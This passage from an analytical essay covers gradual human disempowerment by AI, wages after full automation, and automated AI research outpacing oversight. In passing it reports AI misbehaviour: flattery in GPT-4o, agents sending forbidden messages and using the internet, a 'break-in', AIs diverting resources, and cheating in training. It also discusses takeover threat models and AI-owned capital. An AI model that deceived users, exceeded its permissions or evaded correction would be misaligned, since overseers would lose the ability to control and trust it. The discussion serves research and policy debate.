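People could try to use politics or culture to correct the economy. If they lost their jobs, they might vote for laws that protected human work, or come to admire firms that employed people. But Kulveit and colleagues think the economy can instead reshape politics and culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to lobby against such laws and to persuade the public that automation is good. As they grow richer, they can afford to do more of both. A state that depends on their taxes has reason to listen, and it could use AI to influence citizens' opinions and so make it harder for them to organise.

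Humans could lose influence even if no company or country wants that result. Suppose two firms have equally good AI, but one lets its AI run the business while the other's managers meet to discuss each important decision. If an AI can work through the equivalent of a meeting in seconds, the second firm may lose customers and investors before its managers have met. Its owners can see the danger of handing over control and still conclude that their own restraint would only put them out of business.

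How much this matters depends on whether caution costs firms money once or continually. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal wealth. If the careful group loses a tenth of its wealth once and then grows as fast as the other, it will own about 47 per cent of the total from then on. If human oversight instead reduces its growth from 30 to 25 per cent a year, its share falls to about 12 per cent after 50 years and keeps shrinking. Critics of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues tend to expect a one-off cost, because a trustworthy AI could make money for its owners without further supervision. The paper's defenders expect a lasting cost, because checking that each new AI is trustworthy may always be slow and expensive.

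The process could begin well before AIs run firms by themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that human workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team's work might fit its human members' values less well than what they would have done without AI. If the team were also faster or more capable, it would win business anyway, and more of the economy's important work would depart from what people value.

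### A challenge that accepts the forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu expect automation to spread across the whole economy over decades, through ordinary firms and markets. Kulveit and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. Slow change would give people time to get used to each step, and they would never face an obvious emergency. Because millions of AIs would share the work, switching off any one of them would achieve little. Firms would make the changes because they were profitable, and the changes would be legal because parliaments and company boards would approve them.

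The Mechanize founders' three arguments about takeover therefore give little reassurance about gradual disempowerment. An AI that faithfully serves a company may help it dismiss its staff and lobby against their interests. If the trade argument is right, AIs will work within the law, but Kulveit and colleagues assume that too. Repeated deployment is more relevant, because people could notice harm and change course. But much of the pressure to fix a bad product or policy comes from customers, workers and voters, and gradual disempowerment takes away their means of applying it.

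None of this would appear as a failure in a growth model. *GATE*, for example, assumes a benevolent planner, and so assumes the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues expect society to lose.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully counts a loss of influence as a catastrophe only if people lose their practical ability to shape important goals and challenge decisions, and also permanently lose any realistic means of getting it back. A country that lets AI run its tax office meets neither condition if it can still take the job back. Kulveit and colleagues believe gradual disempowerment could meet both conditions. They write that human flourishing takes substantial resources, so a permanent, worldwide loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction or something similar. Extinction is the weakest part of their argument, because keeping everyone alive would cost a tiny share of a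 hugely expanded economy, and even a few people with some power left might insist on it. Kulveit and Barnett also disagree about whether a peaceful and comfortable loss of control would be bad.

### Would owners and officials keep control?

Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that most people could lose their influence. But he points out that the owners of AIs would receive the income from AI labour and could have AIs invest it. Heads of government and the leaders of AI companies would also keep their formal powers. He does not see why these people would compete so fiercely, or change their beliefs so drastically, that they lost control too. Without misaligned AI, he expects a small number of humans to end up with power.

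He therefore regards gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of looking at two familiar dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of human power. He thinks all humans could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either of those dangers.

Kulveit replied that whether his argument relies on misalignment depends on what the word means. He thinks people could still be disempowered by AIs that are aligned in the narrower sense of doing what their developers want and handling conflicting wishes tolerably well. But if an aligned AI has to carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the danger comes from misalignment. Most engineers use the word in something like the narrower sense. An AI that writes an effective advertisement for a harmful product is aligned with the advertiser, and Kulveit worries about a society of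 such AIs.

Kulveit also doubts that presidents and chief executives control their institutions as much as Davidson assumes. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name. Medieval kings had much say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king can do neither. Kulveit expects governments to align their AIs with the state rather than with any individual. The officials at the top might then do little more than approve what the AIs had prepared. If the AIs obeyed the president personally, Kulveit would see the country as turning into a dictatorship and would expect citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

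A reader pointed out that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. This history looks more like a violent takeover followed by a series of surrenders than a gradual drift, but it supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

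Davidson asked why officials who saw their power slipping away would not simply change the AIs' goals, and why an AI devoted to the state would neglect the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues have no fully convincing answer to either question, and their argument explains how most people could lose influence much better than it explains how everyone could. Even if only most people lost influence, that would still be a serious problem for the growth forecast, because those who own no shares in AI companies and hold no office could be left powerless while a few hundred others stayed in charge.

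Culture raises a similar disagreement. Davidson expects people with money to decide which culture succeeds, because producers want to please them. He also expects that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were thriving. Kulveit replied that culture helps shape what people want, and that influence does not require wealth. He cited anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing discussion on X and, he believes, the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk. Another reader was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI made engaging material very cheap, groups that favoured humans could hold people's attention even with 1 per cent of the total funding.

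Even if the danger always involved some misalignment, it would be worse if humans were no longer economically important. One contributor to the discussion observed that terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments needed them. There are exceptions, but a ruler who destroys the workforce usually destroys the source of his power. Full automation would remove this reason for restraint, so a moderately misaligned AI or a moderately bad government could do far more harm.

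### Could AIs warn people in time?

If AI is capable and honest, people could ask it where their society is heading. Davidson thinks political leaders and company heads would want truthful advice about threats to their own power and would act on it out of self-interest. Such AI could also help ordinary people follow politics and invest their savings. Davidson also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

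This works only if somebody offers such advice and people want it. Leaders today often choose bad advisers even when good ones are available. Davidson himself imagined AI companies that stopped selling frank models because customers preferred flattery and the frank models made the companies look bad. He thought this was unlikely to go far, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers. An AI might also diagnose the problem correctly but refuse to help a user campaign against the government, because its developers had trained it to stay out of such matters.

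Anthropic's researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold distorted beliefs, make judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They reported that users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what the model said. The company also found that potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common, although it believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial. A developer that trained its models on immediate ratings could unintentionally make such conversations more common still, much as OpenAI did with flattery in 2025.

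Taking advice can itself reduce a person's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the loss as

disempowerment = *V*(alone) − expected *V*(with the adviser)

*V* measures how well the person does by the goals they had at the start. Good advice increases the second term, so the result can be negative when an adviser leaves someone better off. The paper's concern is that influence grows as the relationship continues. Under its assumptions, people then become less able to get what they want by their own choices, even though their goals have not changed. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes the goals themselves, which is what Kulveit fears most about culture. The argument is mathematical and not based on observing real users. It still shows why "ask the AI" is an incomplete safeguard, since the people who rely most on an adviser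 are the least able to tell when they should stop.

### Rules, treaties and resistance

Governments already prevent many kinds of harmful competition, such as selling unsafe food. Davidson thinks they could do the same here, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. Each could cooperate as long as the others did, and AI could help them negotiate and check that everyone kept their promises.

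One of Kulveit's co-authors was less hopeful. Even when cooperation would benefit everyone, the parties have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it. Leaders may also knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave their domain to an AI. Others then have to match them or fall behind. Promises could also be difficult to check. In the most pessimistic scenario Davidson could construct, one country's AI can't trust another country's AI without inspecting its training data and code. The second country refuses because it can't know whether the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

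In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Their AIs don't seek power, but they give users a little of what those users want and divert more than 99 per cent of the resources to worthless projects. People adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement and treat warnings as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought changes that large were unlikely, partly because years of work by millions of AI researchers would probably improve alignment in the meantime.

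He also asked why anyone should work on the problem now, since people could study a gradual process as it happened and use better AI to deal with it, whereas a coup or sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. This applies the founders' argument for iterative deployment to society as a whole. It is fairly persuasive for the early stages but weaker for the later ones, when the people who most want change have the least power to bring it about.

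In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the danger grow but none that holds it back, so that society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, for instance, has stronger traditions of protecting workers than the United States.

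These differences make a single, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. If some countries kept people in important roles and did well, others could copy them. But if those countries grew more slowly, the pressure to compete could eventually lead them to weaken their protections.

Jedlička's examples of protest are less reassuring. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get good enough ones from AI. Striking gives no leverage to people whose employers no longer need them. Protesters could still vote, sabotage data centres or take to the streets, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces too. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before AI becomes very powerful, as people react to what they think is coming. Such conflict would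 make the peaceful transition in the founders' forecast less likely, even if the protesters lost.

### Measuring a gradual loss

People can respond in time only if they notice what is happening, and economic statistics will not necessarily tell them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture in each country. It combines four scores:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

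Production is the share of widely consumed work that people mainly created, and selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people made. Participation measures how much people interact with one another compared with how much they interact with AI. Diversity compares the range of languages, styles and values in AI-made culture with the range in human culture. Each country would choose its own weights, which add up to 1.

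Combining the four scores into a single index could hide a serious change. With equal weights, the index would drop by only 15 points if human control over what people see fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Publishing the scores separately would avoid this.

Interpreting the scores is harder. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures for AI use don't distinguish between uses that give people more power and those that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting more of what she wants. A teenager who uses AI to make a film she could never have afforded to shoot would lower the production score, even though she gained a way to express herself. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to find out whether people who use AI in a particular job still direct the result.

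Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a more direct approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They advise governments and companies to track who belongs to the groups whose agreement actually settles a decision, and how many members are human. For example, a central bank might find that its committee still voted on interest rates but had not departed from the AI's recommendation in five years. That could mean the advice was excellent or that the vote had become a formality, and the bank could not tell which from the record alone.

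They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people. It would need staff who still knew how to do the work, records they could understand, and procedures for deciding without AI. A hospital could try this for a day, but it would be much harder for a country whose last human tax inspectors had retired. Keeping a reserve of trained people also costs money every year, which gives a government under financial pressure a reason to let them go.

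## Property, wages and human income after full automation

Barnett expects the automation he works towards to destroy most people's earning power. His essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers at every task, including physical ones. He gave a one in three chance that human wages would fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He does not expect people to starve, because he thinks they will live on other income. Their welfare would then depend on what they own or receive from others, and on whether they can keep it.

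### Why wages could fall

In a competitive market, firms pay workers roughly what one more worker would add to output. AIs that can do any job increase the supply of labour. If they multiply faster than the factories, roads and machines they work with, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, ten times as much labour with no extra capital would halve wages. Barnett finds such a fall in wages plausible because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take vast planning and slow permitting.

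AI would also help to build railways and invent better machines, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because he treats land and energy as inputs that investment cannot expand. Before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population had to share a fixed amount of farmland, and most people stayed poor. Technology has since overcome that limit, but Barnett doubts it always will. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

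How soon a shortage of land would substantially lower wages depends on the share of world income that goes to landowners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) put the share for all natural resources at about 5 per cent. In a model like Barnett's, with that share and no new technology, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would lower wages by about 30 per cent. With a share of 50 per cent, it would lower them by 97 per cent. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time and approach 100 per cent only near the limits of technology. A wage collapse within 20 years would therefore be more likely to come from a shortage of machines than of land.

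When humans do all the work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. If AIs can replace those workers, wages can stay below that level, because AIs need hardware and energy but no food. Barnett expects AIs eventually to do more work than a person using the same amount of energy or less.

### The price of a copy

Restrepo's growth model shows where wages would settle. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most

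wage = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to reproduce the person's work and *A* is what a unit of computing power adds to output. If the computing power that replaces an accountant rents for $2 an hour, no firm will pay an accountant more than $2. Some jobs may stay human, but only because people do them for less than the computers would cost.

Let *H* be the computing power needed to reproduce everything that humans do, and *Q* the computing power the economy has. Labour's share of income is then at most

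*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Workers receive at most 10 per cent of income when *Q* is nine times *H*, and at most 0.1 per cent when *Q* is 999 times *H*. Their share tends to zero as computing power keeps growing. Economists put labour's share today at around 60 per cent.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. They would earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy that makes the best use of everyone must pay workers at least that much on average. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs land, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of people as a group, but a worker who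 owns no land could still end up poorer.

Restrepo and Barnett disagree less than it seems. Restrepo predicts that wages will rise, assuming that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Barnett's prediction that wages will fall depends on something else being scarce too.

Wages could also fall suddenly. Restrepo finds that if a lack of good algorithms limits automation, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and wages in an occupation drop when AI learns its last remaining task. If a lack of computing power is the limit, wages change smoothly and workers have time to move between tasks. The economist Anton Korinek, in his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, likewise says that wages would probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then collapse. Years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people won't need another source of income.

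### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade if each specializes in what it gives up least to produce, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a person can either repair one bicycle or draft one contract in an hour, while an AI can repair ten bicycles or draft a hundred contracts. In the time it takes to repair one bicycle, the AI could draft ten contracts, but the person could draft only one. The person should therefore repair bicycles and leave the contracts to the AI. If there were only a few AIs, all busy with contracts, the person might earn up to the price of ten contracts for each repair.

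Now suppose that anyone can start another copy of the AI for 50 cents an hour. A copy repairs ten bicycles an hour, so a repair costs 5 cents, and a person who does one an hour earns 5 cents. Repairing bicycles is still the person's comparative advantage, since an hour of drafting contracts would earn only half a cent. Both sides still gain from the trade, but eight hours of work earns the person 40 cents, which is not enough to live on if a day's food costs more.

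Barnett argues that comparative advantage shows that trade benefits both sides, not that it pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly concludes that new jobs may appear, but that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee that their wages will be above any given level. Restrepo adds that even in David Ricardo's original theory, a sufficiently large country, which here would be the AI economy, makes both goods and sets their relative prices.

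Even the 5 cents may be too optimistic. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, Patel argued that firms would design their production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow, so a human working among them would slow production and introduce errors. Trammell agreed. If managing a person costs more than their work is worth, a firm will not hire them at any wage.

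### Living without wages

Barnett answers that people will have other income. In a later online discussion, he listed interest, dividends, sales of assets, welfare, charity, help from family, and jobs such as childcare in which customers may prefer a human. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made the fullest case that these would be enough. They argue that machines cannot replace most workers without also producing enormous wealth, and that people who own even a little capital could then retire comfortably.

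The forecasters expect the welfare state to support people who own nothing. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 per cent of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They say that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They doubt that the rich could prevent this, since they have not managed to abolish progressive taxes or large welfare programmes so far.

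The estimate depends on a different tax system, since today's relies heavily on wages. Capital is the obvious alternative, but Trammell and Patel consider it hard to tax because investors can move it abroad. Full automation would make moving it easier, since a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce.

Barnett and colleagues also compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, and can retire at 50. Qatar shows that a small group can live well from other people's work, but its citizens also control the government, the police and who may stay in the country. Humans might not keep that control in a fully automated economy, where AIs would also do the work of the police.

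People might still earn some income from jobs that customers want humans to do. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the opening part of Patel's interview, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print made by a person than for one made by an AI. Telling them there were 500 copies greatly reduced what they would pay for the person's print but did not change what they would pay for the AI's. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist, and that many jobs could survive because people want a human to do one part of them, such as explaining a medical diagnosis.

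Trammell expects such jobs to be a small part of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once machines supplied all the yurts, yogurt and transport anyone could want, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines made thousands of new products possible, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

There is also the matter of who pays. AIs have no obvious wish for a human barista, so the customers would mostly be other people. Let *R* be what humans receive from property, welfare and charity, and *m* the share of their income that they spend on one another's services. Their total income is then

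*R* / (1 − *m*)

Human service jobs can spread property income among more people, but they can't replace it. If people spend half their income on each other's services, their total income is twice their property income. But if they have no property income, their total income is zero. They could still sing to each other and mind each other's children, but they couldn't buy food produced by machines.

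### A thousandth of a much larger economy

The optimists' argument is strongest when growth is very fast. If world output doubled every year for ten years, it would grow 1,024-fold, and humans would need only about 0.1 per cent of it to have as much income as they started with. With 1 per cent, they would be ten times richer. The Mechanize founders forecast much slower growth, but at 30 per cent a year the same increase would take only about 26 years.

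The 0.1 per cent figure is an average for everyone, and property is very unevenly distributed. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an ordinary house does not help build robots. Barnett and colleagues consider the danger of destitution small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out most of the world. Trammell told Patel that even modest savings could grow substantially if returns were high enough, and that poor countries should start investing in the AI economy now.

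People would also have to own assets that gain value from automation. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Index funds make that mistake easier to avoid today because they hold a small piece of every listed company. They leave out private firms, but Trammell says that, excluding the tiniest companies, these account for well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies.

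The human share of the economy can also shrink through ordinary spending. Suppose everyone's capital doubles each year before any spending, and humans spend a tenth of theirs while the other owners reinvest everything. A human share of 1 per cent would fall to about 0.35 per cent after ten years and 0.005 per cent after fifty. Humans would still grow richer, but more slowly than the other owners.

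That matters most for things whose supply is fixed, such as land. The illustration works for goods that machines can make in any quantity, but not for land. If landowners keep receiving 5 per cent of a total income that grows 1,024-fold, rents must rise 1,024-fold. A field that cost $100 a year to rent would cost $102,400, and people whose income had stayed the same could afford about a thousandth as much land. Food prices need not rise by as much, because AI might find ways to grow food on far less land, and people who already own their homes would not pay the higher rents. But anyone who has to rent land would need to keep the same *share* of world income, not just the same income, to rent the same amount.

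Barnett's essay describes the same danger, that AIs could use land for computers and energy and make food too expensive for anyone who lives on wages. When someone later asked him about AIs legally buying up farmland, he said it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he thought this unlikely because automation would make it very easy to provide for everyone's material needs. There would probably be enough physical resources to do so, at least for a long time, but whether people would receive them depends on who controls them.

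The illustration also assumes that someone enforces the human claim. As Erdil has argued, AIs would gain little by seizing such a small share, but its owners would also have little to defend it with. In his essay, Barnett concedes that humans might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI might then turn out to have been bad for them. He also calls welfare and charity especially promising sources of income if alignment ensures that AIs keep supporting human well-being. His answer to the collapse of wages therefore depends partly on AI staying aligned.

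### Whether the old economic categories still apply

In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit argued that most economic writing about AGI takes such conditions for granted. Economists reduce a complicated world to a few numbers and equations. In his view, the mathematics is usually right, but the result depends mainly on what economists chose to leave out, and choices that suit an economy of humans may not suit one full of AIs.

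Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Kulveit points out that AIs might own capital and spend money on their own goals, so production would no longer serve only human consumers. He also questions the assumption that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by explaining consequences or offering new experiences, and the law protects children from some kinds of influence because they are easily led. Much more capable AIs might be able to influence adults in a similar way. If an AI adviser persuaded a man to give his shares to a cause it favoured, in a standard model this would count as a voluntary choice that made him better off.

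Kulveit stresses that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Ownership is often just a row in a database, and colonial, communist and other despotic governments have often refused to respect property rights.

Full automation also blurs other economic concepts. Economists modelling competition have to count the competitors, but AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, so a thousand copies of one system might act as a thousand sellers or as one. Economists also separate capital, which people own, from labour, which people do. A tractor is clearly capital because it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. People can manufacture and own an AI as they do a tractor, but it can learn and invent like a worker. The distinction was already unclear in slave economies, where the law treated workers as property.

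Kulveit then estimates how much hidden assumptions could weaken a forecast. If an argument relies on ten of them and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being right (0.6^10). But this calculation is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and several of his tend to be true or false together. For example, a state that still answers to its citizens could protect their property, limit manipulation and decide what AIs may own.

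### Economists' replies

Kulveit named *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example of the problem, and put the chance that its central assumptions would hold at about one in a hundred. In that essay, Trammell and Patel argue that without redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI replaces labour and who save the most afterwards. In *Dos Capital*, published soon after their essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already agreed that this follows from their assumptions, but objected that they had simply assumed humans would survive, stay in control and remain the main owners of capital. He found it odd to worry about which humans would own the galaxies when AIs might own them instead.

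One reader told Kulveit that forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share hold up despite his criticisms. That seems right, since AIs could raise output whether or not they were consumers. His criticisms do much more to weaken claims about who will benefit. The same reader thought Kulveit had two objections to Trammell: AI might be misaligned, and law, markets and democracy might break down. If those were the only objections, a short disclaimer would be enough. If AI had a 60 per cent chance of being aligned and those institutions had an independent 60 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of both would be 36 per cent, far above Kulveit's one in a hundred.

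Kulveit answered with an example in which neither condition fails. A rich donor sets up a foundation, run by AIs, to advance science. The AIs do exactly what the donor asked, keep the patents and reinvest the income. No AI is misaligned in the usual sense and nobody breaks the law, but none of the money reaches people. Trammell and Patel's own essay makes this more plausible, because they expect foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly to receive a growing share of income. A democratic government could tax such a foundation, but only if people still controlled the government.

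Economists are divided. One who responded to Kulveit largely agreed, and complained that cautious extensions of old models are much easier to publish because reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups. Before Kulveit's essay appeared, Brian Albrecht had commented on Trammell and Patel and defended starting from basic economics because nobody has good intuitions about the very distant future. Imas conceded to Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include politics. He worried that people who depended on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, and said that owning shares would make them more secure.

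Trammell has not answered Kulveit point by point, but he and Patel have written about power. They argued that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, not only because they are needed to produce them, so democracy might survive the end of useful labour. Kulveit replied, in comments that Mowshowitz summarises, that the human share of useful force would also go to zero, so threats would not work.

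Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider how people could keep some control. A basic income gives citizens only a payment and a vote. A state wealth fund adds the powers of a large shareholder, and distributing shares gives those powers to citizens directly. At the extreme, each person could own some valuable equipment fitted with a *kill switch*, a device for shutting it down or even destroying it. Switching off machines would then replace strikes. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be immensely dangerous if done badly.

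They also think it may be too fatalistic to expect states to abandon people who no longer work. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people, and this could continue. But the precedent is limited, because today's pensioners used to work, have working relatives and live among voters who expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, nobody paying for the transfers would expect to need them in the same way.

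Trammell told Patel that he thinks the present insistence on human judges, jurors and legislators is transitional, because AI-run political systems would probably out-compete the others once they were much more efficient. That makes it harder to count on democracy for the protection he and Patel hoped it would provide. Shares and kill switches would need protection too, since AI-run courts could cancel the shares and AI engineers could disconnect the switches. Trammell and Ho warn that the politically feasible options may start to shrink, so people would do best to secure such rights while employers and governments still need their work.

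## What changes if AI research is automated first

How long people have to secure such rights depends partly on which work AI takes over first. Erdil and Besiroglu expect automation to spread through the whole economy over decades, with AI research as one occupation among many. In his April 2025 conversation with Patel, Erdil accepted that things would be different after a software-only intelligence explosion, though he and Besiroglu consider one implausible.

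The founders' arguments rely on alignment, correction and trade as safeguards that partly back each other up, since each could keep people safe if the others failed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each safeguard independently had a 30 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together less than 3 per cent of the time. If a sudden acceleration of AI research raised the chance of failure to 80 per cent for both correction and trade, all three would fail together about 19 per cent of the time, even if alignment were no harder than before.

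### The feedback loop

Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, made the case for such an acceleration in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. AI companies can train models on small research tasks that a computer can check, such as finding a bug in a training program or bringing a small model to a given score more efficiently. He expects much of this skill to carry over to larger projects. Once AIs match the best human researchers, they could build smarter AIs, which would do better research in turn. His median forecast is that AI would then advance as much in one year as it would in four or five years at the present rate. He compared five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5.

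Companies could not build new data centres that quickly, so better algorithms would have to make up for the missing computing power. Patel doubted they could. He attributed much of AI's recent progress to training data based on human experts' judgement, and cited the sum Google was reportedly paying for Mechanize as evidence that such data is valuable. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. He thought AIs would struggle most with decisions about very large experiments, because a company can run only a few of them.

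In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

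The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

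Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than twice the research effort, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose progress normally comes half from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, then

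software speed-up = √(labour speed-up)

A threefold improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a two- to threefold improvement for software, which implies four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Anyone who oversees this research may therefore have to check ten days' worth of work every day, unless AI speeds up the checking equally.

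The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model. They now think an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They call for a pause or a substantial slowdown because they believe that companies are not on track to align such a system and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous.

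METR's estimate concerns how quickly models improve, not what they would do with power, so the forecasters' view of alignment does not follow from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

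Others disagree about how much the estimate should change people's views. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

### Less time to correct faults

Faster research most directly weakens the argument for iterative deployment, because models would improve more while developers look for a fault. For three delays from 2025 and 2026, the table shows how much progress developers would make in the same time if research sped up.

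| Fault | Time before the developer recognised it | Progress at twice the ordinary pace | Progress at five times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 2 days | 4 days' worth | 10 days' worth |
| OpenAI agents' forbidden messages and internet use | 8 weeks | 16 weeks' worth | 40 weeks' worth |
| Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 | 7 months | 14 months' worth | 35 months' worth |

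If AI progress were five times faster than usual, Anthropic would have discovered its January break-in after almost three years' worth of progress, about the gap between GPT-4 and Mythos 5. By then the company would have replaced the faulty model several times, and a fix for the old model might not work on the new one.

AI can speed up the search for faults too. If models improve *c* times as fast as before, and developers find and fix faults *s* times as fast, the progress between one correction and the next changes by a factor of *c*/*s*. If both speed up fivefold, that progress stays the same. Anthropic's automated researchers outperformed experienced humans at reducing ten known faults, which suggests that *s* could be large wherever good tests exist.

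Greenblatt expects *s* to lag behind *c*, because it is much harder to check whether someone has foreseen the dangers of a new training method than whether a score has improved. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support. It estimates the length of job, measured by the time a person would need, at which AI succeeds half the time. That length is about 20 times as great for software jobs whose results are easy and inexpensive to check as for METR's standard set of tasks. AI also can't do much to speed up courts and regulators, or to reveal harms that emerge only after years of use.

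### How cheating could grow

The claim that alignment is tractable by default is about what training does to a model, but it may also depend on how fast AI advances. Developers currently correct problems in training by noticing bad behaviour, tracing it to its source and changing the data. Greenblatt thinks they could lose this ability once AIs design most of the training and humans no longer understand it.

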